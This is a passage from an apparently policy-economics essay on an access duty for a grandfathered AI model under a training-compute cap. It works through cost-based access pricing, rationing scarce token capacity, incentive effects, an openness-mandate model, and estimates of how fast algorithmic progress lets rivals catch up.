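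For a grandfathered model, an operating condition seems the best choice, provided the cap statute sets out the main terms. Otherwise each owner could negotiate a weaker version in private. A waiver condition would be useful mainly as a stopgap.

### Working out the price

Suppose the owner expects to sell 500 trillion tokens a year for three years. That is 500 million batches of a million tokens each year, so the training cost per million tokens is:

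*$3 billion ÷ (3 × 500 million) = $2*

Running the model costs another $3 per million tokens, which makes the cost-based price $5. The owner charges its own customers $15. Marketing, billing and customer support account for $4 of that, an expense the owner avoids when another company serves the customer. The retail price minus the avoided cost is $11.

The $6 gap between the two prices is what the owner earns after covering all the costs counted so far. On 500 trillion tokens it comes to $3 billion a year, enough to pay for the training again every year. The formula determines who gets this money. An access seeker with the same $4 of retail costs breaks even at $15 if it pays $11 for access, and at $9 if it pays $5. At the $5 access price, competition could push the consumer price well below $15 if there is enough capacity.

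Some of the gap is a real cost that the $5 leaves out, the return investors expect on the $3 billion they supplied before the first sale. If the owner recovers the money in three equal year-end payments with a 15% annual return, each payment is $1.31 billion. That raises the training charge from $2 to $2.63 and the price to $5.63. At a 30% return, the price would be $6.30.

Failed training runs could affect the price more. If the owner had also spent $3 billion on models it abandoned, including that money at a 15% return would raise the price to $8.26. A regulator should include some spending on failures, because nobody can develop models without them, but it would have to stop the owner from labelling ordinary research as a failed run.

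A cap could also prolong the model's commercial life. If the model sold for six years instead of three, at the same annual volume, the training charge would fall to $1, or $1.59 with the 15% return. If the regulator left the price at $5.63, the owner would recover its investment with that return after three years, then collect another $1.31 billion a year. The regulator should therefore keep a running total and end the training charge once the owner has recovered its investment. Retail-minus pricing would not correct for the longer life, because the retail price might stay at $15 for as long as nobody could lawfully offer a better model.

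Distillation would have the opposite effect by shortening the time the owner has to earn its money back. Leicht doubts that developers could recover their research spending if rivals distilled each model within six months. In this example, having only six months of sales would raise the training charge from $2 to $12. The regulator should probably set a separate fee for any customer it allows to distill the model.

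### Sharing scarce capacity

A fair price does not help an applicant that cannot get any tokens. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. During a shortage, a low access price may not benefit consumers either. A company that buys a million tokens for $5.63, spends $4 on retail work and sells them at the old price of $15 keeps $5.37. It has no reason to cut its price if it can sell every token it gets.

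Suppose outside customers can have 200 trillion tokens a year but ask for 400 trillion. The table shows three ways to divide the supply, in trillions of tokens.

| Applicant | Request | Most it would pay per million | Pro-rata shares | Auction | Reserve of 50, then auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software | 50 | $7 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Coding tool | 150 | $10 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| General chatbot | 200 | $12 | 100 | 200 | 150 |

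**Pro-rata shares** are quick to calculate but reward exaggeration. If the coding tool's developer doubled its request to 300 trillion, its share would rise from 75 to 109, and the hospital company's would fall from 25 to 18. The regulator could ask for signed customer contracts as proof of need, but a start-up has few.

An **auction** removes the reason to exaggerate, because bidders pay for what they win. Here the chatbot company would take everything at about $10, the price at which the coding tool drops out. That is $4.37 above the regulated price, or about $870 million a year in total. If the owner kept the money, it would profit from the shortage and have less reason to add chips. The duty could instead require it to spend the money on capacity for access seekers. The owner's chatbot division should not bid, since it would only be paying its parent company. A limit on each buyer's share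 would stop one rich company from taking the whole supply.

**Reserved capacity** protects the hospital company, which could pay the regulated price but not the auction price. However, somebody has to decide which uses deserve a reserve, and every industry will claim to be essential. Unused tokens would go to waste unless the owner could sell them at short notice. A small reserve, with the rest auctioned, looks best in ordinary conditions. Pro-rata cuts would suit a sudden breakdown, when there is no time to hold an auction.

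### What a cap does to incentives

Because a binding cap already forbids larger training runs, an access duty would mainly threaten investment in better algorithms, safety work and service.

The gains from such work can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports a similar pattern for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The tests used different settings, so the smaller differences may mean little.

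In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to Pachocki's perplexity proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) considers loss a useful research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Two of the problems, in Lorica's summary, are that developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which is hard to align, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A cap on all training computation would also restrict reinforcement learning, but developers would still have a strong reason to look for better methods.

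An access duty could weaken the owner's reason to improve its model. Suppose the owner spends $300 million on a new training method that makes each million tokens worth $2 more to customers. If it had to supply the improved model at cost from the first day, it would at best recover its spending, and it would lose $300 million if the method failed. Six months of exclusive use would earn it up to $500 million. The duty could therefore cover each new version only after six months. Access seekers would always be behind the owner's own products by a known delay.

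Safety work needs different treatment because the owner may earn nothing extra from it. The regulator could include audited safety spending in the access price, so that access seekers paid a share. The owner could charge more for faster responses, as long as it charged its own products the same rates.

### How an openness mandate can backfire

A duty that regulates access but not the price can make customers worse off. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in a theoretical model with two periods and three companies. An incumbent supplies an AI model, a deployer adapts it into a product for users, and an entrant offers an alternative in the second period.

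The incumbent first chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, *η*, which stands for the information, tools and rights it makes available. The deployer then chooses how much effort, *Q*, to put into adapting the model, and users use the product in proportion. The deployer's cost in the first period is:

*cQ₁² ÷ (1 + η₁)*

Here *c* is the general level of adaptation costs. More openness lowers the deployer's cost, but it also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adapt later, because the deployer can reuse what the incumbent published. Experience favours the incumbent, since a deployer that has worked with its model can adapt it more cheaply the next time. The strength of this effect is *k*. If the two suppliers offer equal terms in the second period, the deployer stays with the incumbent when:

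*kQ₁ ≥ η₁*

When experience matters little, the incumbent does best to publish everything, charge the high fee and let the deployer leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. If experience matters more, it still charges the high fee but restricts openness to keep the deployer (Defend). If experience matters a great deal, it charges the low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and becomes reluctant to switch (Dominate).

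Suppose the law requires full openness. In the cases Xu and colleagues study, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer for the second period, so it charges the high fee in the first. A deployer that would have paid the low fee without the law may adapt the model less in the first period, despite the extra openness. The deployer gains in the second period because the entrant's model is cheaper to adapt.

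In one of their numerical examples, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 0.5 or 2.5, *c* is 1 and *η* can be at most 1.5. If *k* is 0.26, the formulas imply that the mandate cuts first-period effort from 5.4 to 3.1 and raises second-period effort from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare, which combines all three companies' profits with the benefit to users, falls from about 159 to 154. If *k* is 0.25, the mandate raises welfare from about 145 to 154. With these numbers, the mandate lowers welfare only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis allows. This loss can also disappear if the deployer's experience is useful with other models.

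The theory fits a grandfathered model poorly, because it assumes that the entrant's model is about as capable as the incumbent's. If no lawful model comes close, the owner has little need to offer a low fee to keep its customers, so there is no discount for a mandate to remove. The risk of losing discounts is greater for at-cap models, which is another reason to leave them out of the duty.

Xu and colleagues also point out that a rule on fees alone may lead an incumbent to reduce openness, so the illustrative duty covers documentation and tools as well as price. They do not test whether controlling both fees and openness would work. A subsidy can also leave the deployer paying more. In another example, a subsidy of 0.5 per unit can lead the incumbent to raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy. A government that wanted to help hospitals pay for a grandfathered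 model should therefore regulate the model's price before subsidising it.

### How long a tenfold lead lasts

The duty ends when lawful rivals catch up, which depends on how fast developers learn to get more from the same computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests. They then related capability, *C*, to training computation, *F*:

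*C = a × ln(F) + b*

The number *a* shows how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated *a* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (*e* to the power 0.297/0.168). If that continued and the methods spread to everyone, the time needed to close the tenfold gap in this illustration would be:

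*ln(10) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years*

At the threefold yearly improvement assumed in earlier examples, catching up would take 2.1 years. Faster catching up would also raise the price. If the owner had only 1.3 years to recover its $3 billion, the training charge before any return would be about $4.60 instead of $2.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so the gap could close in seven months or never. Much of the uncertainty comes from *a*, which they could estimate for only three families of Meta's Llama models. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests an even faster rate. A critic replied that this result depends on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. That is a good objection to using 60 as a general rate, but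 a grandfathered model could be inefficient in the same way, and rivals would then overtake it quickly.

Older rates may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Capabilities did not accelerate as much, according to Radar Digital, and researchers disagree about why.

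The figure of 1.3 years depends on newcomers learning the leaders' methods, which the leaders try to prevent. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Public methods alone might close the gap more slowly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training techniques cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or a little less than twofold a year. At that rate, a tenfold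 gap would take about 3.6 years to close. The tests covered only pre-training, at no more than 10^19 FLOP, so they are a rough guide to large models. They still suggest that an order to disclose training methods should also cover how the company selects and prepares its data.

Incumbents can also run more experiments, because the cap limits the computation used to train each model, not the total used for research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computation to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a newcomer with the same staff and a tenth of the computation would advance at about 35% of the incumbent's speed. Some of the incumbent's discoveries may also be less useful in smaller training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence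 explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP but cuts the computation needed by a factor of four at 10^25.

Kaplan's December account shows how much methods matter. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

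Under the illustrative cap, anyone could legally match the training computation of most of those Claude models, so the duty would not apply to them. A rival could use as much computation and still fall short because it lacked Anthropic's methods. Kaplan's account therefore weakens the argument that a cap by itself protects the leaders and strengthens the argument that secrecy does. According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that AI companies usually keep even their training computation secret for competitive reasons, and that regulators should also look at what models can do.

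The owner of the grandfathered model would also keep improving it. A newcomer might match the original version after 1.3 years but still trail the version on sale. If further training improved the owner's model as fast as new methods improved the newcomer's, the gap would never close. A fixed end date could come years too early or too late, so the agency would have to compare the models every year.
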